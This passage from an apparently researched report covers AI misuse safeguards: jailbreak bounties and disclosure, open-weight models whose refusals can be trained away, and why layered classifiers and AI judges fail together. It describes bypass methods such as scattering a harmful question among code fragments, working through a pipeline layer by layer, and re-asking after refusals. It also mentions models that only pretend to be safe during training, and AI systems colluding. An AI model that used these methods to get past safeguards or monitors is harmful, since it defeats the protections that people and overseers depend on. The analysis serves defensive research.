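| Range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
| Effect of better tools elsewhere | None | Lowers the rating |
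| Log4Shell | 10 in 2021 and still 10 | Serious before disclosure, 0 now |
| Who maintains it | An association of security teams | Anthropic and its partners, as a draft |

A moving baseline makes sense for misuse, since attackers can choose their model. But it also means a developer's rating can improve because its competitors have released more dangerous models.

Another problem with adding the four scores is that a public trick that gives attackers a little help with many tasks can outscore a secret technique that gives expert-level help with one. The power to raise a rating is meant to deal with such cases, but it leaves the most important ones to somebody's judgment.

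People have had similar arguments about CVSS for years. Resilient Cyber cites research suggesting that fixing flaws in order of CVSS score reduces risk no better than fixing them at random, because the score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the machine. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its patching deadlines on CVSS. *CVSS is dead to us*, on daniel.haxx.se, explains that curl's developers no longer use the score either and give each flaw a rough severity of their own. But experts interviewed by CyberScoop thought most of the criticism was unwarranted, since defenders need a quick indication of how serious a flaw is.

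Resilient Cyber expects the jailbreak scale to have the same weakness. A technique that makes a customer-service chatbot misbehave is a much bigger problem in an agent that controls a company's servers, but would get the same score in both. The newsletter would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, and suggests OWASP, a software security organisation developing a broader AI scoring system. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project, but it is reasonable to worry about companies grading flaws in their own products.

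### Who will take a report?

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, an essay on adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. The essay broadly welcomed bounties for jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, it advised developers to define clearly what counts as success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Jailbreaks can be harder to reproduce than bugs because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

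They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work. In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe writes that they also advised companies to have mature security management first, or they may mishandle the reports. They left several questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models.

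Developers had already tried paying for jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. In February 2025, it invited the public to get past its new classifiers and obtain answers to eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, an average of about $15 per hour spent, which made the testing cheap but would be poor pay for a specialist. Later that year, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version of the classifiers.

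OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology. In 2025 it offered $25,000 to the first person who could get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with a single universal jailbreak. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all their prompts and findings, so outsiders learn how well the safeguards worked only if OpenAI tells them.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticise these agreements. Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks also bars researchers from discussing jailbreaks without permission, even after they have been repaired. A researcher who finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company. In ordinary software disclosure, researchers usually wait a few months and then publish.

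Anthropic's newest programme is more open. It launched on HackerOne when Fable 5 returned, and covers cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies what they find, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because of government pressure over cybersecurity, since its programme for biological and chemical weapons is still closed. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also have kept that programme closed because publishing a jailbreak for biological weapons could do more harm.

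Most other companies offer less. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these buttons give people no way to describe a jailbreak method. They also note that rapid response can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, but only if someone can send the developer those examples.

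Legal risk may discourage companies from accepting reports, because a report on file could later help a victim prove that the developer knew about a danger and did nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by a published standard and notify every affected company at once. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and might gain work from such a system. But software has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University began passing reports of flaws to the vendors concerned.

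In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same centre's process. The tool will help only if developers act on the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

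## Systems that cannot be patched: old devices and open-weight models

A developer can fix a jailbreak only while it controls the model. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download a copy that the developer can never update. Similarly, millions of older devices have flaws that attackers know about and that will never be patched.

### Why some devices never get a fix

Some cheap devices have no way to receive updates. Others could receive them, but the maker has closed down or ended support. Owners may have forgotten about a device or not realise that it contains a computer. Fixes can also be held up when they have to pass through more than one company. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Broadcom Wi-Fi Flaw Lets Attackers in Range Run Code as Root* (2026) describes a flaw that lets anyone within Wi-Fi range take over certain routers without the password. After Broadcom, a chip company,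 has a patch, each router maker will still have to add it to its own software and distribute it.

Home routers often keep working long after support ends, so their owners have little reason to replace them. Attackers collect such devices into botnets, networks of hijacked machines that they control remotely. *Konieczna wymiana routerów. Nowy botnet atakuje urządzenia D-Link* (Karas, 2026) describes AryStinger, a botnet of more than 4,300 routers that criminals used to disguise where their traffic came from. *Тысячи заражённых D-Link, сбои связи как маскировка реальной компрометации* (Antipov, 2026) reports that attackers were still exploiting flaws from 2013.

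Other botnets are far larger. In March 2026, the US, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure behind four that had taken over more than three million routers, cameras and similar devices (KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026)). In November, Google disrupted another, made up of 1.3 million Android devices. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) reports that Google linked the back door in the devices' built-in software to the manufacturer, so waiting for the manufacturer's updates would not have helped.

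The maker of a medical device, such as a hospital scanner, tests and certifies a particular combination of hardware and software. A hospital that installs a Windows update by itself may void that certification, so it waits for the maker. US regulators say that makers don't usually need new approval for a security fix, so much of the delay comes from testing and from misunderstanding the rules. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England's National Health Service, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. In 2024, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 14,000 addresses exposing healthcare systems, though many were image servers and patient-record systems rather than bedside machines.

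Industrial controllers run the pumps and motors in factories and waterworks, and stopping them for an update can mean stopping the plant. Sometimes there is no update. In 2021, researchers disclosed that Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers authenticated the company's programming software with a secret key, which an attacker could extract from the software. Rockwell offered no patch that removed the problem, but advised customers to keep the controllers off the internet and to turn a physical switch that blocks remote reprogramming. In 2024, Censys counted about 145,000 industrial control services from all makers on the public internet, a third of them in the United States.

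### Protecting a device without fixing it

The simplest substitute for a patch is to disconnect the device. In January 2025, US regulators warned that a patient monitor made by Contec could send patient data to an outside address, and that no patch was available. They told hospitals to unplug its network cable, or to stop using the monitor if they needed to watch patients remotely. Disconnecting a device is effective, but the owner loses the functions that depend on the connection.

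Many owners never isolate their devices. In late 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over at least 75 controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, 34 of them in US water systems. The controllers were reachable from the internet, and many still had the factory password, "1111". Partial isolation can also fail. Home routers normally block connections from outside, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet infected devices behind them through other devices on the same network that were already relaying strangers' traffic.

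An owner can also put a filter in front of the device to block requests that look like known exploits. This is quick to set up, but like a narrow jailbreak repair, it can miss the same attack written differently. When companies filtered for the text that triggered the Log4Shell flaw in 2021, attackers soon found other ways to write it. A filter is also hard to add for a home router, because the router is usually the outermost device in the house and only the internet provider can filter traffic before it arrives.

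Replacing a device solves the problem if somebody pays for it. In June 2023, the security company Barracuda told customers to replace hacked email appliances even if they had installed its patch, and supplied new ones free. In February 2026, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to remove unsupported devices from the edges of their networks within a year and a half. Most owners get only advice, and in July agencies in several countries were still urging organisations to replace neglected routers after more break-ins by Russian state hackers (Vargas 2026, *Russian hackers keep finding their way into critical networks through neglected routers*). The EU's coming requirement of about five years of updates won't help with devices already sold, and five years is much less than the age of AryStinger's oldest flaws, which were 13 years old.

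Governments have also started cleaning up other people's devices. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI got a court's permission to send commands to hundreds of US routers in a botnet run by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The commands deleted the malware and blocked its communications. SecurityWeek quotes the Justice Department as saying the "vast majority" of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Restarting a router undid the protection. By November 2024, the company SecurityScorecard was reporting that the group was rebuilding its network from similar old routers.

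The FBI did something similar in 2026 against Russian military intelligence. According to iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies*, the Russian campaign had reached over 18,000 routers, most of them unsupported or unpatched. The hackers had changed the setting that tells a router where to look up internet addresses, which let them send users to sites they controlled. The FBI changed the setting back on the US routers and closed the hackers' way in. *Justice Department Counters Russian Military Intelligence Unit Attack On US Targets* (2026) notes that owners can reverse the changes with a factory reset. A clean-up therefore interrupts an attack but doesn't repair the device, and the Justice Department still told owners to replace unsupported routers.

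### What releasing a model's weights does

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them and has enough computing power can run the model privately, change it and pass it on. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, but cannot recall one whose weights it has published (CTC Sentinel, 2026).

Most of the layers that protect a hosted model do not protect an open-weight one. The developer has no accounts to ban and no traffic to search. It can publish a safety classifier with the weights, but users can leave it out. The model still tends to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove that tendency. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) puts the computing cost of weakening refusals in the models it tested at about $35. This is close to the $58 that FAR.AI estimated for jailbreaking Grok 4.5, but Grok's developer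 can repair a jailbreak. Someone who removes an open model's refusals can publish the altered version, which others can then use without paying for the training.

An attacker may not need to alter the model. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's hacking skills, the model refused only occasionally, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Released models differ from old devices in whom they endanger and how long they last. An unpatched router mainly endangers its owner and the people on its network. Attackers can use it against others as part of a botnet, but each router adds only a little traffic. A released model can help attackers target anyone, including people who have never used it. Routers also eventually break or get replaced, while a model can be copied indefinitely as long as one copy survives.

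In another respect the model is less dangerous, because its abilities stay roughly fixed while defenses and rival models improve. A model that could break into most servers in 2026 will find fewer of the same holes in 2028. However, attackers can give an old model better tools and more computing time, and AISI has found that models do better in tests when they can use more computing. Attackers can also switch to a newer open model as soon as one is released.

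### Removing knowledge before release

Developers can't add safeguards to an open-weight model after release, so researchers have tried to build them into the weights. The most promising method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, whereas an attacker would have to add that knowledge to a model trained on filtered data.

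O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed biology text that could help someone build a weapon from the training data, and found that the models performed as well as before on general tests but poorly on questions about biological threats. The models still did poorly on those questions after up to 10,000 steps of training intended to restore the knowledge. The University of Oxford (2025), where some of the researchers worked, described this as more than ten times better than earlier methods.

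Ten thousand steps cost little to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, a team led by AISI researchers, calculated in October 2026 that reversing the 2025 filter would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker had suitable data and knew how to train a model. The filter was a large improvement, but the earlier safeguards were so easy to remove that the cost was still very low.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models trained on proteins instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release the weights. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins.

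As the unfiltered models got bigger, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and other proteins. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on other proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. The filter's effect varied greatly between viruses, and most of it came from one family, the retroviruses.

The team then trained the filtered models on the missing kind of data. Even the largest recovered its general skill with viral proteins for less than $80 of computing, using under half a percent as much data as its original training. The cost rose with model size, so recovery might be expensive for a model hundreds of times larger. The estimate excludes the work of finding the data, though most of the data is public. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily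 durable against fine-tuning", meaning further training on chosen data. The experiment measured skill with viral proteins, which is only a rough guide to how much a model would help someone cause harm.

Filtering still stops people who lack the skill to retrain a model, but that protection may weaken too, because AI agents can increasingly do this kind of technical work for their users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

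An alternative is to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training and delete those before release. A developer could then publish the reduced model and keep the full one for vetted users. Other methods try to make a finished model resist retraining. These methods are hard to compare because researchers have tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. To allow comparison, *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine kinds of attack on 21 open models. Later work, including *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), has kept finding easy ways around published defenses. An attacker who has the weights can also keep trying in private for as long as they like, whereas failed jailbreaks on a hosted model may get an attacker's account banned.

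### How long defenders have

The "adaptation buffer", the time defenders have to prepare, ends when an open-weight model catches up with the closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and the simulated network had no defenders.

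Neither model that AISI tested had matched the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts but couldn't take over Chrome's JavaScript engine in any of 41 cases. The best closed models took it over in about 20.

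The gap doesn't seem to have closed since. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3. The gap in general ability may be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

A few months' difference matters a lot when patching is slow. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on its first day, and the share of unpatched machines halves every 87 days once a fix is out, in line with Moody's median for exploited flaws. The table shows what share of machines are still exposed when an open model catches up.

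| Gap between closed and open models | Exposed if the fix is ready at once | Exposed if the fix takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 9% | 14% |
| 7 months | 18% | 30% |
| 4 months | 38% | 62% |

Even the last column may be optimistic, since by November developers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported through Project Glasswing. For a router that no longer gets updates, the extra months help only if the owner replaces it in that time.

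The buffer also starts earlier for defenders with access to restricted models. A hospital without such access, or without staff to act on what a model finds, may benefit little from the buffer.

### The case for open release

Open models have large benefits, some of which closed models can't provide. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, as AISI itself does for safety research. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use a small model on a phone with no signal to identify diseases in cassava leaves.

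Users of open-weight models also don't depend on the developer's decisions. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, every customer lost it for over two weeks, which can't happen with a model the customer has already downloaded. In one small comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a laboratory method for removing human cells from patients' samples, while four open models answered it (bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026)). Open models are often much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help small companies test their defenses as much as they help criminals.

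Defenders do use open models this way. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument fits large companies with skilled staff, but Papadatos is probably right about most hospitals.

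Supporters can also argue that one more release adds little risk if equally capable models are already available. This argument is good for a model that trails other open ones, but weak for the first open model to reach a dangerous new level. A national ban would have limited effect, because many leading open models are Chinese and President Xi Jinping has publicly called for openness in AI (Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

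Developers can reduce the risk and still release the weights if they first run the model as a hosted service, where they can add safeguards while outsiders test what it can do. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment on July 23, but most organisations need far longer than eleven days to patch their systems.

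## Whether layered defenses fail independently

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove all its safeguards at once, but the developer of a hosted model can keep several layers of protection around it. None of these layers is reliable enough alone, so the developer counts on at least one of them stopping each attack. How much protection this gives depends on how often the layers miss the same attacks.

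### The multiplication argument

Let *m*₁ be the share of attacks that the first layer misses, *m*₂ the share that the second misses, and so on. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all *n* layers is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

If three layers each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three would fail together only 0.1% of the time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten such layers would all fail once in 10 billion times. But if the ten always failed together, they would fail 10% of the time, the same as a single layer.

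Layers that fail together more often than chance predicts have correlated failures. One reason is a common cause. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta factor, *β*, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. If every layer misses a share *m* of attacks, then *n* layers together miss roughly

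*βm* + ((1 − *β*)*m*)ⁿ.

The table assumes that each layer misses 10% of attacks.

| Layers | Missed if independent | Missed if *β* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Adding layers reduces only the second term. In this example, halving the probability of a common-cause failure would nearly halve the misses, while adding a third layer would hardly reduce them.

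Assuming independence can therefore make a design look much safer than it is. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defense for government chatbots, estimates that 0.045% of one kind of attack would get past its layers if they failed independently, but about 8% if their failures were strongly correlated. These figures come from modelling rather than testing. Even 8% would be much better than the single layers it considers, which let through over 90%.

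Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some attacks are hard for every layer to catch. Suppose two unrelated layers each miss 2% of ordinary attacks and 82% of hard ones, and one attack in ten is hard. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but together they miss 6.8%, rather than the 1% expected if they failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), following a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, expresses the joint miss rate as the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance between what is hard for one layer and what is hard for the other. An intelligent attacker makes this worse by sending only hard attacks, 67% of which would get past both layers.

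### Programs that make the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make systems reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and having the computer take a majority vote of the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the separate versions would fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every version on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

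Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Five agent systems, given the original specification, produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if they had failed independently.

The most common mistake was again geometric. The specification required programs to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far bigger than the smallest one that contains them. Using a different company's agent often didn't prevent shared failures. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

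Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, although much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for over half of all the individual failures. Some groups of three still gave the wrong answer on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on the same input.

### Monoculture and the CrowdStrike outage

In September 2003, a month after the Blaster worm, Dan Geer and six other security specialists warned in a paper about the risks of a software monoculture. Nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it almost everywhere. A trade group that included Microsoft's competitors published it, but worms had just spread in the way the paper described.

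Diversity also has drawbacks. When most people use one system, its maker can protect them all with one automatic update. An organisation that runs two systems is less likely to lose everything to one worm, but a spy who needs only one way in can look for flaws in either system. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on whether the attacker has to defeat every component or just one.

On July 19, 2024, the common fault was in a security product, CrowdStrike's endpoint detection software Falcon. Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel, and CrowdStrike sends it frequent small updates that describe new kinds of attack. One of these updates used 21 fields where the software supplied only 20 values. Falcon therefore read past the end of an array, an ordinary memory-safety bug, and crashed Windows.

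CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but millions of machines had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. A backup server was no help if it had received the same update. Some customers had chosen to receive new versions of Falcon late, as a precaution, but that setting didn't cover this type of update. No attacker was involved, and a company without this extra layer of defense would have avoided these crashes.

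### Measuring the overlap between AI safeguards

An AI agent that can run commands can delete a database in one step, so companies often add gates that check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used 560 actions that gates should block to test whether they fail independently. One gate was a fixed set of 174 text patterns. The others were AI judges, language models that decide whether to allow an action.

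| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected together | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into a number of independent layers:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share that the whole stack misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. The rules and the judge were worth about two layers, as the multiplication argument predicts.

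Using judges from different companies made little difference. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth about 1.3 independent layers under a stricter count that treats passing an action to a human as a miss. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar overlap in a language task, where nine models from seven families provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

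The result for fixed rules is less certain. The 1.3% in the table represents only seven actions, and Yang's formal test did not establish that the rules and judges were independent. Most of the actions came from Yang's own project, which had also tuned the rules on some of them. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions on cloud-computing tasks they weren't designed for. On another team's collection of risky commands, pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

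The study also did not include attackers who adapted to the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them. The study covered dangerous actions by agents, such as leaking a password, but did not test safeguards against human misuse. A list of text patterns would probably do much worse at recognising a disguised question about biology than at recognising a command that deletes files.

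### A stack under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven layers of jailbreak safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. The automated attacker knew the defenses and kept improving its prompts. One layer was a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the request and the answer. The other six included text filters, an extra instruction to refuse, and probes, simple classifiers that check the model's internal signals for signs of harm.

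| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best single layer apart from the guard model | 65% |
| Six layers without the guard model, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| The same six layers, tested together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven layers | 2% |

The six weaker layers together did worse than their separate results predicted, and the seventh layer provided nearly all the protection. But a different attack, in which another AI model rewrote the prompts, got past the seventh layer 19% of the time with far fewer attempts. One of the text filters blocked every attack that ended in a string of gibberish but none that used fluent sentences.

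Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly on the unprotected model. Two runs tended to succeed on the same harmful requests about as consistently as two different safeguards tended to fail on the same ones. Much of the overlap between layers may therefore come from some requests being easier to get answered than others. Whatever the cause, a developer who multiplies the layers' separate miss rates will underestimate how often an attack gets past all of them. The percentages come from an old, weakly protected model, so they are weak evidence of how well current models are protected.

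### Why misuse layers share faults

AI companies commonly build their classifiers from their own language models. Anthropic, for example, has used versions of Claude Haiku to guard larger Claude models. Models in one family learn from much of the same text, so they may misjudge the same unusual phrasing. The similarity also helps, because a jailbreak works only if the main model understands the request and the classifier doesn't recognise it. A classifier with the same abilities would be harder to fool, but developers usually choose smaller ones to save money.

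Classifiers trained on the same examples can also have the same gaps. If a company generates its examples of harmful requests from one list of forbidden topics, every classifier trained on them may miss a topic that isn't on the list.

Most of the layers also have to judge the request from the same words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers scattered a harmful question among harmless pieces of computer code and told the model to reassemble it and disguise its answer. The request and the answer both looked harmless, so a single prompt got past both classifiers.

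Anthropic replaced the two layers with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, although that comparison is based on 13 weaknesses in the old system and two in the new one. In this case, one layer with more information seems to have worked better than two.

Attackers can also work on the layers one at a time. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one in 100 variations of a prompt. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about a million tries. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, and can keep whatever defeated one layer while working on the next, about 300 tries are enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack by McKenzie and colleagues that broke a safeguard pipeline stage by stage. Developers can make this harder by giving the same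 response whichever layer blocks a request, but honest customers want to know why their requests failed.

The effort a staged attack takes adds up layer by layer, as in an exploit chain, rather than multiplying. OscarD argues that a sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so defenders might do better to spend their money on one strong layer. That argument fits Alotaibi and Ahmed's results quite well.

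### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by alignment methods, which aim to make an AI model's own behavior safe. This is a different problem from stopping human misuse, but some of the methods can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. They judged whether each of seven methods would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in the model's abilities, or a model that only pretends to be safe during training.

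Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three would fail under the same five conditions, and the two that use AI supervision would also fail if AI systems colluded. If this is right, a developer who uses human ratings and then AI ratings to train a model to refuse should not count the two as independent layers.

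Other methods had different weaknesses. Representation engineering, which changes the model's internal signals directly, failed under only two of the conditions. Combining it with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, would in principle cover every condition except training that generalizes badly. It isn't clear, though, that debate is affordable.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They make yes-or-no judgements and don't estimate how likely each condition is. Their table also marks iterated amplification, in which people split tasks among weaker AIs, as free of problems with deception and collusion, but they warn of both in the text. The analysis is most useful for asking what would defeat several methods at once.

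### Checks that don't depend on the wording

Some safeguards, however, have little to do with how a request is worded. An identity check fails when someone steals an account or lies about who they are, and a clever prompt doesn't help with either. A delayed review can catch a jailbreak that worked at the time, because analysts can search the stored traffic again after learning about the technique. Physical barriers depend even less on wording. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon must still obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and a jailbreak won't fool a supplier that checks its customers.

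This reply is largely right, but the way a company organises these checks can make their failures correlated again. If analysts review only the conversations that a classifier flagged, they will miss whatever it missed. Ghanem also warns that people who see a machine's output before forming their own judgment are no longer independent of it. A company can reduce both problems by giving reviewers some randomly chosen conversations and hiding the classifier's score until they have decided.

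Identity checks have a more serious weakness when they control the other safeguards. A thief who takes over a vetted Mythos 5 account gets past both the identity check and the cybersecurity safeguards, so the account works like the shared power supply in OscarD's example. Physical barriers, which have no equivalent in many cyberattacks, aren't fully independent either, because a jailbroken model may help an attacker solve the laboratory problems that would otherwise stop them.

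### Which layers add most

The value of a new layer depends on how many of the attacks missed by the existing layers it catches. Suppose a stack misses 5% of attacks. Adding a layer that catches 90% of all attacks, but only 10% of those the stack misses, would reduce the miss rate to 4.5%. Adding one that catches only 50% of all attacks, but also 50% of those the stack misses, would reduce it to 2.5%.

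The largest gain usually comes from the first good classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding classifiers to a model that relied on its own training to refuse cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. A second classifier of the same kind adds less. Cunningham and colleagues got better results by combining a classifier with a probe, which takes almost no extra compute because it reads signals the main model has already produced. The errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, even though the probe and the classifier were trained on the same kind of data.

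After that, a check that uses different information will probably add more than another model reading the same text. Such a check might verify who is asking a dangerous biological question, or apply a fixed rule to an agent's actions. Yang added fixed rules to each possible set of three AI judges and counted the dangerous actions that the rules caught and all three judges had missed. The total was 86, compared with 22 when a fourth judge was added instead. But if passing an action to a human counts as catching it, the totals are 31 and 21, so the rules' advantage depends partly on whether someone is there to review those actions.

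Every layer that can block a request also adds false alarms. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the guard model alone refused 26% of a set of harmless requests chosen as counterparts to the harmful ones. All seven layers together refused 83% of them and still let through almost as many attacks as the guard model alone.

Testing each layer separately can lead a developer to spend money in the wrong place. Yang added rules for cloud computing to the original rule set, which then missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions on its own, under the stricter count. But the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that three judges had all missed.

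## Tolerable losses and irreversible harm

Even well-chosen layers of defense let some attacks through, so how good they need to be depends on how much harm one successful attack does. Society has tolerated many successful attacks on computers because each usually did limited damage that people could repair. The worst misuses of an AI model may do extensive or irreversible damage.

### Why people live with insecure computers

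Butler Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, proposed the modest goal of making computers as secure as things in the real world, and having people believe that they are. Most houses are easy to break into, but a lock keeps out casual intruders, and the police catch enough burglars to make burglary an unattractive career. A bank vault would protect people's belongings much better, but it is expensive and inconvenient, so they use one for only a few valuables.

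Lampson, who worked at Microsoft, thought people treated computers the same way. They didn't buy secure systems, mainly because the danger was small and security was a nuisance. He considered bugs a secondary reason. He made an exception for national security, where the stakes are higher and no court can punish the attacker. Schell wanted a verified kernel for a similar reason.

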